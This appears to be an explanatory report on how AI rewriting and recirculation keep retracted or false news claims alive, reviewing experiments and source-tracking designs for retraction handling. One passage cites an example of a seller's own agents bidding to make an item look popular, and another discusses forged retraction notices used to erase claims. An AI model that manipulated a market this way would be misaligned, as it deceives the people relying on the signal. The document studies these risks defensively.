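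Writers passed on each other's exaggerations long before the process was automated. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues, which examined news about health research that had found only correlations. When a university's press release overstated the evidence for a cause, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't. This suggests that many reporters passed on what they received, though it doesn't prove that the releases caused the errors.

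Researchers study this kind of change with transmission chains, in which each person retells a story using only the previous person's version. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran these chains with a language model and found that it tended to preserve the same kinds of content as people do, including negative and threatening details. If newer models do the same, a detail like an ignored safety warning would tend to survive several rewrites.

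In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested much longer chains. They gave GPT-4o 21 roles, such as a neutral news agency, a medical expert, a young parent and a conservative religious leader. Each chain rewrote a short news article 30 times. The researchers call their ten articles "domains", although the articles cover only seven broad subjects, including crime, politics and healthcare.

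After each rewrite, another model checked whether the text still contained the answers to ten factual questions about the original. The team averaged the number of missing answers across the chain and labelled an average of up to one a "factual error", between one and three a "lie", and more than three "propaganda".

| Type of chain | Factual error | Lie | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role throughout | 47 | 97 | 66 |
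| Mixed roles | 13 | 18 | 179 |

Of the mixed chains, 85.2% reached the worst category. Neutral and expert roles were much more stable when used alone in a chain, with an average loss of fewer than two of the ten answers, compared with about 5.5 for the young parent. In many of the worst chains, most of the loss happened between the fifth and ninth rewrites.

The category names are misleading because the score treats a missing fact the same way as a false one. A rewrite that accurately reported six of the ten facts and left out the rest would score four and count as "propaganda". The results show that long chains lose information, but not how often they add falsehoods. Newsrooms are also unlikely to rewrite a story 30 times, or to alternate between agents with the personas of a religious leader and a lifestyle influencer.

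In some mixed chains, the number of missing answers rose to five and later fell to one or zero. An agent that sees only the previous version cannot recover a lost fact unless it guesses or already knows the story, so some of these apparent recoveries may be scoring mistakes by the model that did the checking.

A rewrite can keep every fact and still change how certain the text sounds. In one example from *Same Change, Different Meaning*, an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" without a new measurement. The paper also raises the possibility that an editor notices such a change and then rewrites the surrounding text to fit it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. The distortion of certainty built up in one direction in some chains and levelled off in others.

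In the factory story, a few rewrites could turn "newspaper A reported that the owner had been warned" into "the owner ignored warnings". The second version is more certain and adds an accusation that A never made. It also leaves out A's name, so an agent that later receives A's retraction notice can't tell from the text that the notice applies.

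## How errors persist when generated articles become sources

Once an automated site publishes a generated article, other systems can use it as a source for later articles. This recirculation can keep a claim in use long after the original newspaper has retracted it, because later writers may never look at the newspaper's page.

### How one report turns into two sources

In the factory example, agency B rewrote newspaper A's report that the owner had been warned, and the automated site published its own story. Suppose a second automated site, D, searches for background on the fire a week after A's retraction. It finds B's rewrite and the first site's story, which agree about the warning, and publishes an article citing both. D's article appears to have two sources, but neither did any reporting on the warning.

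A program that checked D's sources for retractions would find none, because B and the first site haven't retracted their articles and D never cited A. D's article is also newer than A's notice, so a search that ranks recent pages higher may list it first. The next site to look up the fire could then find three articles that mention the warning.

An article can also supply a claim to later writers without endorsing it.

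| Form of the article | Example | Contains the full claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the claim | "The owner had been warned." | Yes |
| Rejects the claim | "Reports that the owner had been warned are false." | Yes |
| Reports a dispute | "Some outlets say the owner had been warned; others disagree." | Yes |
| Omits the claim | "Twelve people died in the fire." | No |

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured these separately. The main score for whether an error persists in an article is

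U = P × (1 − R).

P is 1 if the article contains the complete false claim and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the article explicitly rejects the claim. U is therefore 1 when an article endorses the claim or reports it as disputed, and 0 when the article rejects or omits the claim.

That scoring works for claims known to be false, the only kind Liu used, but it would need changing for retractions. After A's unexplained notice, an article calling the warning false would get the good score of 0, although nobody has shown that the warning was false. An accurate article explaining that A had reported a warning and then withdrawn the report would get the worse score of 1.

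### Five rounds of articles about twelve facts

Liu took twelve facts from two fact-checking datasets and from NASA records, and changed one detail in each. In the false versions, the guitarist Carlos Santana was born in 1948 instead of 1947, and a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars took place in Houston instead of Washington.

Four models wrote about each fact for five rounds, producing two articles per round. Their instructions were to write a short article for a general audience from the material supplied. For each article, the model received twelve items:

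- six with the false version;
- two with the correct version;
- two with shared background;
- two that depended on the branch of the experiment.

Liu split each run into two branches after two shared rounds. In one branch, the last two items were articles the model had written in the previous round, while in the other they were more outside material. Liu matched the items' length and position, so the branches differed only in the content of those two items. No article stayed available for more than two rounds, so a claim could last only if the models kept repeating it.

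Each branch ended with 96 articles. The table uses the counts from the main judge, which was itself a language model.

| Final articles | Outside material only | With returning articles | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 | 2.1 to 13.5 |
| Complete and not rejected | 70 | 74 | +4.2 | −4.2 to 11.5 |
| False claim endorsed | 22 | 14 | −8.3 | −22.9 to 6.3 |
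| False claim rejected | 15 | 18 | +3.1 | −3.1 to 10.4 |
| Incomplete version of the claim | 6 | 2 | −4.2 | −9.4 to 0.0 |
| Correct version adopted | 25 | 22 | −3.1 | −9.4 to 3.1 |

Liu emphasises that complete false claims became more common while endorsements became rarer. Only the increase in complete false claims has an interval that excludes zero. The fall in endorsements and the rise in U, which Liu chose as the main score, could both be due to chance.

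The rise in complete false claims also comes almost entirely from one model. Kimi-K2.6 made them in 17 of 24 articles before and 23 after, which accounts for six of the net increase of seven. The other three models went from 68 to 69 of 72 articles combined, but they started with little room to get worse. A second judge counted a rise from 79 to 84 across all four models, but a fall from 65 to 63 without Kimi-K2.6. Liu calculated the intervals by resampling the twelve facts and not the models, so they don't show whether other models would behave the same way.

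The evidence that endorsements fell is slightly stronger than the interval suggests. The second judge's count fell similarly, from 19 to 9, and the main judge's count over the last three rounds combined fell from 66 to 41 out of 288. Three of the four models endorsed the false claim less often when their articles returned as sources, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash endorsed it more often.

How often errors persisted varied greatly from fact to fact. When generated articles returned as sources, all eight final articles about Santana gave the wrong birth year without rejecting it. In either branch, none of the articles about Bill Clinton's first inauguration repeated the false claim that he was the 43rd president without rejecting it. The models had probably learned in training that he was the 42nd, a safeguard they lack for recent news.

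### What the outside material was doing

The models mostly repeated what most of their sources contained. The false version outnumbered the correct one three to one in the outside material, and this seems to have mattered far more than recirculation. Even when no generated articles were returned as sources, 85 of the 96 final articles contained the complete false claim.

The same design may also understate the effect of recirculation. When Liu left out the returning articles, three-quarters of the material that replaced them was false. The measured effect might have been larger if Liu had replaced them with accurate reporting or left their slots empty.

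Nobody issued a retraction or correction during the experiment, and the false outside material kept arriving until the end. The results therefore can't show whether a claim would persist in site D's situation, where the original source has withdrawn it and only generated articles returning as sources still repeat it. Liu's setup could be adapted to test this by replacing the false outside items with a retraction notice after the second round and leaving the generated articles in place.

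The articles about the NASA briefing show how a model can present copies of one source as agreement among several. One article contained the sentence "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This accurately described the items the model had received, but the six false items were all copies of a single excerpt. The automated site in the factory example made the same mistake when it referred to "several news organisations".

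In the final round, all eight articles on the briefing in the branch with returning articles mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. In the branch with only outside material, six did the same and two endorsed it. A fact-checker looking only for endorsed falsehoods would prefer the branch with returning articles, even though every article in it gave the next writer the wrong city.

### Removing the detail from earlier articles

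Liu also tested whether editing the returning articles from the second round would help. If an article reported the false claim without endorsing or rejecting it, an edit replaced the false detail with something vaguer. In the NASA case, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Two models then wrote new articles from the original and edited versions.

For the twelve facts, the main judge found the false claim stated in full and not rejected in 35 of 48 new articles based on the originals and 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. When Liu generated a second set of articles from the same material, the counts were 36 and 36. The second judge counted 38 and 34 in the first set, and 34 and 35 in the second.

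The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of Liu's formula for writing an article:

Y = G(X, H)

Here Y is the new article, G is the model, X is the outside material and H is the earlier articles. The edits changed only H, so six of the items in X still mentioned Houston, and one of the new articles stated that most community posts placed the briefing there.

The test was also fairly weak. The edits changed only 28 of 60 earlier articles, counting those for three extra facts that Liu had used for development. Liu kept the 32 unchanged articles in the averages, which pulls any difference towards zero. Editing did make a difference for one of the extra facts, a false quotation. GLM-5.3-Flash repeated it in both articles based on the original version and in neither of those based on the edited version, with the same result when Liu repeated the test. DeepSeek gave that result only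 once.

Liu's experiment suggests that D would still pick up the warning from B even if the first automated site corrected its own archive after A's retraction. Correcting the archive might matter much more once B had also dropped the claim, but Liu didn't test that. Liu recommends that publishers consider whether a general summary needs a disputed detail. That would be easy to try, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much from it while other sources still carry the detail.

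### Generated text in search collections

Liu handed the models their sources, whereas most news systems have to search for them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated what happens when generated text builds up in the collection being searched. They started with documents written by people and 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. The simulation then worked as follows:

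1. Five language models answered each question without searching, and the team added their answers to the collection.
2. A search program retrieved documents for each question from the enlarged collection.
3. The models answered again using those documents, and the team added the new answers.
4. The team repeated the search and the answers until it had added text ten times.

After the first addition, generated text made up between 20% and 58% of the top five search results across the four datasets when the search used an ordinary keyword method. With BGE, which compares embeddings as most agent memories do, its share was between 81% and 86%.

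Adding the generated answers to the collection often improved search results at first. On one set of trivia questions, keyword search found a document with the right answer in its top five results for 62.5% of questions before the answers were added and 82.0% after. But between the first and tenth rounds, the share of questions with a right answer in the top five fell by about a fifth on the two datasets for which Chen and colleagues give averages.

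The models' accuracy stayed about the same even though their search results were getting worse. By the tenth round, nearly all the top documents contained the right answer when the models answered correctly, and almost none did when they answered incorrectly. For many of the questions they got wrong, correct documents written by people were still in the collection but had fallen in the rankings below generated text that repeated the error. Fewer than 1% of answers were changing from right to wrong, or back, between rounds.

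By then, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is less alarming than it seems, because the simulation added no new human writing, while the five new texts per question in each round added up to about 50, enough to fill the whole list. The models had also written each text as a direct answer to the question that the search program then looked up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search methods may have preferred these texts because they were more relevant.

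The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer search systems may rank pages quite differently. According to Liu, the 2026 follow-up *Breaking the Spiral* also links the build-up of incorrect documents to persistent failures on particular questions and proposes a way to balance the rankings.

A bare retraction notice would probably rank low in such a collection, as it might in an agent's memory, because the collection would also contain several generated pages written to answer the exact question. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues never put a notice into their collection.

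### AI-written pages that assistants already cite

AI assistants cite pages that appear to be AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked the pages cited by four assistants using Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 27.8% of Copilot's citations as AI-generated, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), the audit used 712 queries, and Pangram classed about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated.

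Blocking the 25 most prominent domains would hardly change these figures, because they accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. About two-thirds of the 1,754 domains with any such source had exactly one.

Google's AI summaries may favour AI-generated material. *User First Intelligence* describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues of searches on subjects such as health and money. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each document's search ranking.

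These figures show that generated pages reach assistants often enough for recirculation to be a practical concern, but they don't measure how often it spreads errors. An AI-written page can be accurate, and a detector can misjudge who wrote it. Knowing a page's accuracy and authorship still wouldn't establish where its claims came from. Measuring recirculation would require tracing the claims on those pages to their origins.

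### An invented eye disease

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues invented "bixonimania", a condition of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by screens. They then published blog posts and two fake research papers about it. This false claim is easy to trace because they made up a new word for the condition.

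| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post on Medium introduces the name |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears on Preprints.org, a site for papers that have not been through peer review |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears there |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a paper that presents the disease as real |
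| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second fake paper |

The fake papers contained obvious signs that they were invented. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The second fake, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), claims that volunteers were exposed to blue light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

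In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström presents the case as a sign of problems in how people train and use language models. The dates suggest that the first answers came more from search than from training. Developers could hardly have trained a model on a blog post from mid-March and released it by the end of April. The first fake paper went online in the last week of April, so it could not have been the source of any earlier answers.

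Some of the chatbots may have given generic answers without any information about bixonimania when users asked about it by name. Copilot's reply that it was "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" could apply to almost any obscure disease. But other answers gave the invented name in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and a chatbot could not have guessed the name from those questions.

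The Cureus paper gave the disease a second apparent source, this time in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In their discussion of screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said research on the mechanism was under way. It isn't known whether they found the reference through an AI tool, so this may be an ordinary case of citing an unread paper.

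Their measurements of the 250 patients did not depend on the fake paper, but the retraction withdraws those as support too.

Cureus retracted the citing paper 11 days before Preprints.org withdrew the second fake, which had been online for 23 months. A program that searched for papers citing withdrawn work would therefore not have flagged the Cureus paper because of that fake until after the paper had been retracted.

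Preprints.org's withdrawal notice clearly gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. An older copy of *Bixonimania* has no notice and still describes "a recently identified dermatological condition". Both this copy and the withdrawn page include the line "You are already at the latest version", so software can't use it to tell them apart.

After Nature's report, several AI systems began to give corrected answers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they had registered either withdrawal, because they could have learned that the disease was a hoax from news coverage around the world. Tay's comparison of a famous retracted paper with an obscure one suggests that AI systems would be much less likely to correct claims from a preprint withdrawn without publicity. A fair test would have needed answers from the few days between the Cureus retraction and Nature's article.

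### Counting how far an error spreads

Documented cases, such as NPR's false report about Justice Alito, usually give only a minimum for how many outlets an error reached. Bixonimania reached at least three chatbots and one journal, and its unique name made it unusually easy to search for. An error phrased in common words, such as "the owner had been warned", has no unique word, so nobody could find every copy by searching for one.

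The simulations don't fill this gap. Liu followed claims through separate groups of two writers, and Chen and colleagues measured rankings within one collection, so neither study counted outlets. Neither withdrew a source partway through. An experiment that counted outlets and withdrew a source would show how many articles still repeated a claim in each round after its retraction, and how many of those had any other support for it.

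A count of outlets would not be enough by itself. Liu suggests also measuring how much generated text a writer receives, how much its sources overlap, and whether it can reach corrections from independent sources. In the factory example, four pages carried the warning, including A's original report, but only A had done any reporting. After A's retraction, three pages still carry the warning, and none of them independently supports it.

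## What reliable retraction tracking requires

After newspaper A retracts its report on the factory fire, a program must know where each of the three remaining pages got the claim to recognize that they don't support the warning. Retraction tracking means recording these sources and acting on the records when a retraction notice arrives. Computer scientists had worked out most of the logic by the 1980s, but getting accurate records from language models and from other people's articles is much harder.

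### From a notice to a corrected story

When A's notice reaches the automated site, the site's software or staff should do six things:

1. Identify the withdrawn item. They match the notice to A's report in the site's records and mark the report as withdrawn, without deleting it.
2. Find every claim derived from it, including extracted facts, stored summaries, saved verdicts and published stories. They also need to find other outlets' rewrites, such as agency B's.
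3. Test each claim for independent support.
4. Withhold or rewrite the claims that fail.
5. Correct what the site has published, and tell anyone who receives its stories through a feed.
6. Log the notice, the old and new text, and the reason for each change, so that the site can restore a claim if A reinstates its report.

Language models are unreliable at the third step when they have to judge from the text alone. Park and colleagues found that models overlooked support that was still in the text they were given. With good records, ordinary software can do this step by comparing lists of sources.

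### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle described a program of this kind, a truth maintenance system, in 1979. It stored the reasons for each conclusion and marked every statement "in" if the program currently accepted it and "out" if it didn't. When a premise went "out", the program followed the stored reasons to find the conclusions that also had to go "out". De Kleer notes in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) that a statement can go "out" without its opposite coming "in".

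Doyle's program stored only the immediate reasons for a conclusion, so finding the basic assumptions behind it meant tracing back one step at a time. De Kleer's version labels each statement with the sets of basic assumptions under which it holds, so checking whether it still holds after a change takes a single comparison.

In a news system, the basic assumptions are that particular reports are still in good standing. The label of a claim c is

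L(c) = {S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ},

where each S is a set of sources that together are enough to support c. If W is the set of withdrawn sources, then

c stands if Sᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for at least one i.

A claim stands if at least one of its sets of supporting sources contains nothing withdrawn. For example, a claim labelled {A}, {C} is supported by either source alone, so it still stands if one is withdrawn, but a claim labelled {A, C} needs both sources.

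To label a statement that combines several claims, the software merges one set from each claim's label, in every possible combination. It then drops any set that contains a smaller one. Labels can grow very quickly. Ten claims with three alternatives each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets, so practical systems need some limit.

### The factory fire, solved

The automated site reported that 12 people had died at a factory whose owner had been warned. Broadcaster C had confirmed the toll with the coroner, and everything else came from A.

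| Claim | Sets of supporting sources | After A's retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people died | {A}, {C} | Stands, through C |
| The owner had been warned | {A} | Falls |
| 12 people died at a factory whose owner had been warned | {A} | Falls |

The combined sentence needs support for both the toll and the warning. Merging the labels gives {A} and {A, C}, and the software drops {A, C} because it contains {A}. Report A has been withdrawn, so the sentence no longer has support. The site should replace it with one that gives only the toll.

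B doesn't appear in the table because its rewrite supports the warning only as long as A's report does. The correct set is therefore {A, B}, which the software drops because B adds no support of its own.

Suppose the software treats B as independent instead. The warning's label then wrongly becomes {A}, {B}. When A retracts, the rule works as designed, removing {A} and keeping the warning because B has retracted nothing. The site might even add that a second news organisation has confirmed the warning.

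He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, define independence in a way that prevents this mistake. Their method traces two items, u and v, back to their original sources, or roots. The items are independent only if

Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅.

Both A's report and B's rewrite trace back to A, so they aren't independent. A page of unknown origin can't count as independent either. This strict rule will sometimes reject a genuine confirmation. It seems right for an accusation against a factory owner, though perhaps not for a report of a closed road.

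Under this definition, A and C would share a root if A's reporters had also got the toll from the coroner. The toll would still have support after A's retraction, but if the coroner withdrew the count, both outlets' figures would lose their support. To detect that, the site would have to record the coroner as a source as well as the broadcaster.

He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases they wrote by hand. It blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five that had proper support, while a simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19. The test used no language model and didn't trace claims through a full network of sources. The results show that the rules work as intended, but not that they would work on a real news archive.

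A conclusion that needs several sources together loses its support when any one of them is retracted, even if the others are untouched. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, found that an earlier repair method kept any claim with at least one untouched source and failed on such conclusions. In the factory story, that method would keep the combined sentence because C's report is untouched.

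### Getting a model to record its sources

*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested de Kleer's labels on real retractions. Claude processed the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of them retracted, and built a graph of the entities they mentioned and the relationships between those entities. Whenever Claude merged two names for the same thing or wrote a summary, it also had to list the alternative sets of evidence that supported the merge or summary. Choudhary calls these lists receipts.

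Choudhary ran 300 searches on the graph and counted how many returned at least one unsupported item in the top ten results.

| Cleanup after the 61 retractions | Searches with an unsupported result |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Delete only the facts extracted from the retracted papers | 28.0% |
| Apply all the receipts | 0.8% |
| Apply the receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% |

Deleting the extracted facts, which Choudhary describes as current practice, barely helped because most of the contamination was in material built on those facts. Deleting everything connected to a retracted paper removed all the contamination from these searches, but it also removed some results that still had support. Applying the receipts took at most 21 milliseconds and required no model calls.

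Choudhary decided whether an item still had support by removing the retracted evidence and asking the model five times whether it would reach the same conclusion. The model might answer yes because the retracted paper was in its training data, so some items counted as supported may have had no remaining source. This risk is lower for recent news, which won't be in the training data.

The receipts for summaries were often wrong. After the real retractions, following the receipts would have kept four of the six summaries with a clear verdict when they should have been removed. Six is a small sample, but 41% of 109 summaries had the same problem across ten further tests with randomly chosen papers. Each summary had one list of evidence for the whole text, so support for a single sentence could keep all the others.

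When the model had to give a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts were right for all 61 sentences with a clear verdict. In a second test, which removed one type of relationship from the graph, they were right 88% of the time. The summaries also went from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven. Such short sentences may be fine for an agent's memory, but they would make a news story hard to read. A story written from these notes would need its own links back to them.

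Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers doesn't show what the retractions changed, because the model's output varies from run to run. Two builds from the same abstracts differed by 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers produced a difference of only 6,248.

Chae and colleagues' results suggest that the records don't have to be complete. In 50 simulated runs, an assistant received 24 facts about invented companies and ports, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on these facts. Corrections arrived later. In the runs with one of the two models tested, a stored conclusion depended on a corrected fact in 2,630 cases, but the conclusion needed to change in only 682 of them (26%).

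The researchers asked a model to record only the facts that mattered to each conclusion. In the longest chains, the links the model recorded led from a corrected fact to about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. Randomly chosen links, equal in number and overall accuracy, led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The model did better because it nearly always recorded enough facts to guarantee the conclusion.

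For the death toll, recording C can therefore be enough. As long as C's report is valid, A's retraction makes no difference. If C's report later stops being valid, the system must look for other support, so it still needs a way to find A's report and detect that A has withdrawn it. When Chae and colleagues left out a quarter of the facts a conclusion needed, the share of wrong conclusions reached fell to 80%.

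The shortcut saves little when every source is essential. In a second test, the assistant had to look up one fact to find the next, and 94 to 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed. The warning in the factory story is a similar case because it has only one source. In both tests, the corrections supplied a new value, so neither test shows what happens when a source is withdrawn without a replacement.

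### Designs for repairing what depends on a source

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes every record that depends on the invalid source out of use. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and restores only the versions that pass its checks. In the factory story, it would briefly hide the death toll as well as the warning, which is a reasonable trade-off for not repeating an accusation during the repair.

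Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so the system chooses the repairs that maximise

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the value of repairing record i, cᵢ is the cost of repairing it, and λ is the weight given to cost. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system chooses to repair record i and 0 otherwise. The system can repair a record only if it also repairs any affected records that record depends on. In tests, this method restored more than 91% as many records as attempting every repair did, at 57 to 76% of the cost.

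Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in use, while MemoRepair left none. That result follows from MemoRepair's design if it has a complete set of links, so the share of records it restored is more informative. After a correction, it restored 45% of the records it tried to save on one benchmark and 33% on the other. After a deletion, it restored 22% and 5%, respectively. A retraction without a replacement is closer to a deletion, so a newsroom should expect to lose more derived material than it would after a correction.

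*PACMI* keeps records in place and labels each one as active, in need of verification, useful only as history, or superseded. A change to one record passes along links to the records that depend on it. On 300 questions across 100 test cases, it answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

Tracing the links may have contributed little to that result. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions of that kind. The cases were also small enough that the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and the researchers supplied the links by hand.

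The benchmark never tests a case like the death toll, because none of its dependent records should have survived the retraction. PACMI would mark the toll as needing verification once A's report was retracted, even though C still supported it. That mark is a sensible prompt for an editor to check the figure, but an automated site that withheld every marked claim would drop a confirmed figure.

PACMI offers good evidence for keeping old versions of records. A method that rewrote records in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI got all of them right. A news site needs that history to explain what it originally published and why it changed the story.

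Shen and colleagues argue that memory systems lack a validity check when they retrieve a record, and that missing provenance isn't the problem. That fits their experiments, in which somebody had already marked the old policy as revoked. But after a retraction, somebody first has to work out which records to mark, and that requires provenance. Shen and colleagues also caution that querying the same memory twice isn't an independent check, so an agent can't confirm a warning about a record by searching its own notes again.

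*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep such records from the start. They would record what changed in an agent's stored claims, what evidence supported the change, and whether it may spread to other agents. A filter would limit or reject changes that rest on weak evidence and seem to come from manipulation. One of the paper's examples is an auction in which a seller's own agents keep bidding to make an item look popular. B's rewrite has much the same effect, though nobody intends it. But the proposal depends on accurate records, and Choudhary's summaries show that a model can fill them in wrongly.

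*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an agent's output from what supports it. A's report may have prompted the automated site to cover the fire, and so influenced the sentence about the death toll, but C's report is enough to support that sentence. A log that recorded only influence would lead the site to remove the toll if A's report were retracted. The survey found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of records from an agent's sources to its final output.

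### Repairing memory or reading the sources again

An agent that saved nothing and reread its sources each time would have no memory to repair. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared this approach with repairing saved memory, using two small models that had to list a patient's medication from hospital records. In the main test, the hospital's system withdrew a pharmacy document because it belonged to another patient.

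No method listed the withdrawn drug in any of the 288 uses after such a withdrawal. Chu expected this because every method removed the document and anything derived from it before the next use. The result confirms that the removal worked, but it can't show which method is best.

In a companion test, which is closer to the death toll example, another valid document still supported the drug, so the drug should have stayed on the list. In the final test, with 20 patients per model, every method kept it for 18 or 19 of them. Some of the misses may have been ordinary omissions, since the models also left out drugs unrelated to the withdrawal.

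The methods differed much more in how many tokens they used. The table gives the average per patient for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, after a withdrawal.

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Read the current documents again | 1,827 |
| Save extracted facts and redo only the changed document | 4,129 |
| Save facts and summaries, and repair only the affected ones | 7,375 |
| Save facts and summaries, and rebuild them all | 9,717 |

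In the development tests, targeted repair used a tenth to a fifth as many tokens as rebuilding for the repair step. But the agent also used tokens to create the memory and to read it each time it made a list. The documents were so short that the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the originals.

Memory can pay for itself if each use is cheaper than reading the sources again. Roughly, the number of uses needed is

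k = F / s,

where F is the extra cost of creating and repairing the memory and s is the saving per use. In one of Chu's tests, F was 8,213 tokens and s only 12.6, so it would have taken about 652 uses to break even. In most of the others, s was negative and memory would never have paid off.

When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer total tokens than reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of the saving was artificial, because many of the model's extractions from the added documents hit a length limit and left material out. Reading only the permitted sources, the pharmacy documents, used the fewest tokens at every length, and about 5% as many as reading everything for the longest records.

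Rereading may also have helped when a document changed. In one test, a new version of an order doubled a drug's strength. With both models, rereading produced the new strength for all 13 patients, while repaired memory did so for eight or nine. Every time a model missed the new strength, the text it received had included that value. Overall success, which also required keeping the other drugs on the list, did not differ significantly between the two methods.

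Chu lengthened the records only with documents that the task didn't need, but a news archive may hold hundreds of relevant reports on a long-running story. Reading them all for every question could take more computation than keeping a memory, especially if thousands of readers ask about the same event.

The hospital records also came with labels showing which documents the agent could use. Reports about a factory fire don't come with such labels. To add them, the site must know that A has withdrawn its report and that B copied it. Rereading also doesn't correct stories the site has already published.

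A news site would probably do best to link its claims to their sources and, when a retraction notice arrives, reread the remaining sources for the affected claims only. For the factory fire, that would mean rereading one short report from C.

### Objections to tracking

Tracking can't begin until somebody learns of the retraction. Chae and colleagues delivered corrections on schedule, and Zhao's and Chu's experiments also began with a known change. Real publishers may delay a notice, edit the page without announcing it, or never withdraw a bad report. Good records help with delays and unannounced edits because they show which sources the most claims depend on, so a site can recheck those pages most often. But records can't reveal a problem that the publisher hasn't acknowledged.

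Rewriting can also break the links. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, rising to 61.8% when they dropped 5%. A missing link cuts off every record beyond it, so if each link has a 1% chance of being lost, a record ten links down a single chain has about a 10% chance of being cut off.

Chae's results are less alarming, partly because Chae counts only wrong conclusions, while Zhao counts every affected record. The model in Chae's study also tended to leave out unimportant links. Within a single newsroom, paraphrase needn't matter if the software attaches a source's identifier to each claim and keeps it through every rewrite. B's story has no identifier, so the site must look for clues, such as unusual details that also appear in A's report. If the origin is still unclear, the site should treat B as unconfirmed.

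Ordinary software errors can also remove links. For 1,123 prompts in Choudhary's study, the software saved a usage-limit message as the model's answer. Two of the resulting graphs were empty, and a retraction check on them would have found no affected claims. A safeguard that blocked empty graphs from being saved caught the problem.

Someone who dislikes a story might forge a retraction notice, and a system that withdraws claims before anyone reviews the notice would immediately remove what they wanted gone. A site can reduce this risk by accepting notices only from the publisher's own page or feed. The rule for alternative sources also limits the harm, since a forged notice from A couldn't remove the death toll. That rule doesn't protect claims with a single source, which are common in investigative reporting, so a person should review those cases quickly. If the notice was forged, the site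 can use the log to restore the claim.

A publisher may also issue a genuine notice under legal or political pressure. Software can verify who sent it, but not whether the decision was justified. The site should then report that A has withdrawn the story, without saying that the story was false. The site also needs to protect its log of sources, because anyone who can alter it can make a claim disappear without a notice. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found few systems with any reported protection against tampering.

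The cost of tracking depends mainly on when the system records its sources. Chae and colleagues used a separate model call for each conclusion, which took about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair. Choudhary's model wrote its receipts as it created each item. They made up about a quarter of its output and cost roughly 30 cents for the 300 abstracts. A newsroom's software can also log, at almost no cost, which articles it gave the model, although that list will usually be broader than the sources for any one claim. None of these figures includes the time an editor spends reviewing the changes.

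The objection about copies held by others has the weakest answer. The automated site can correct its own story, but it can't make site D do the same. It can send a correction to its subscribers and publish its sources in machine-readable form, so D could trace the warning back to A. This works only if D checks, and Liu's experiment suggests that a claim can persist while other sources still carry it.

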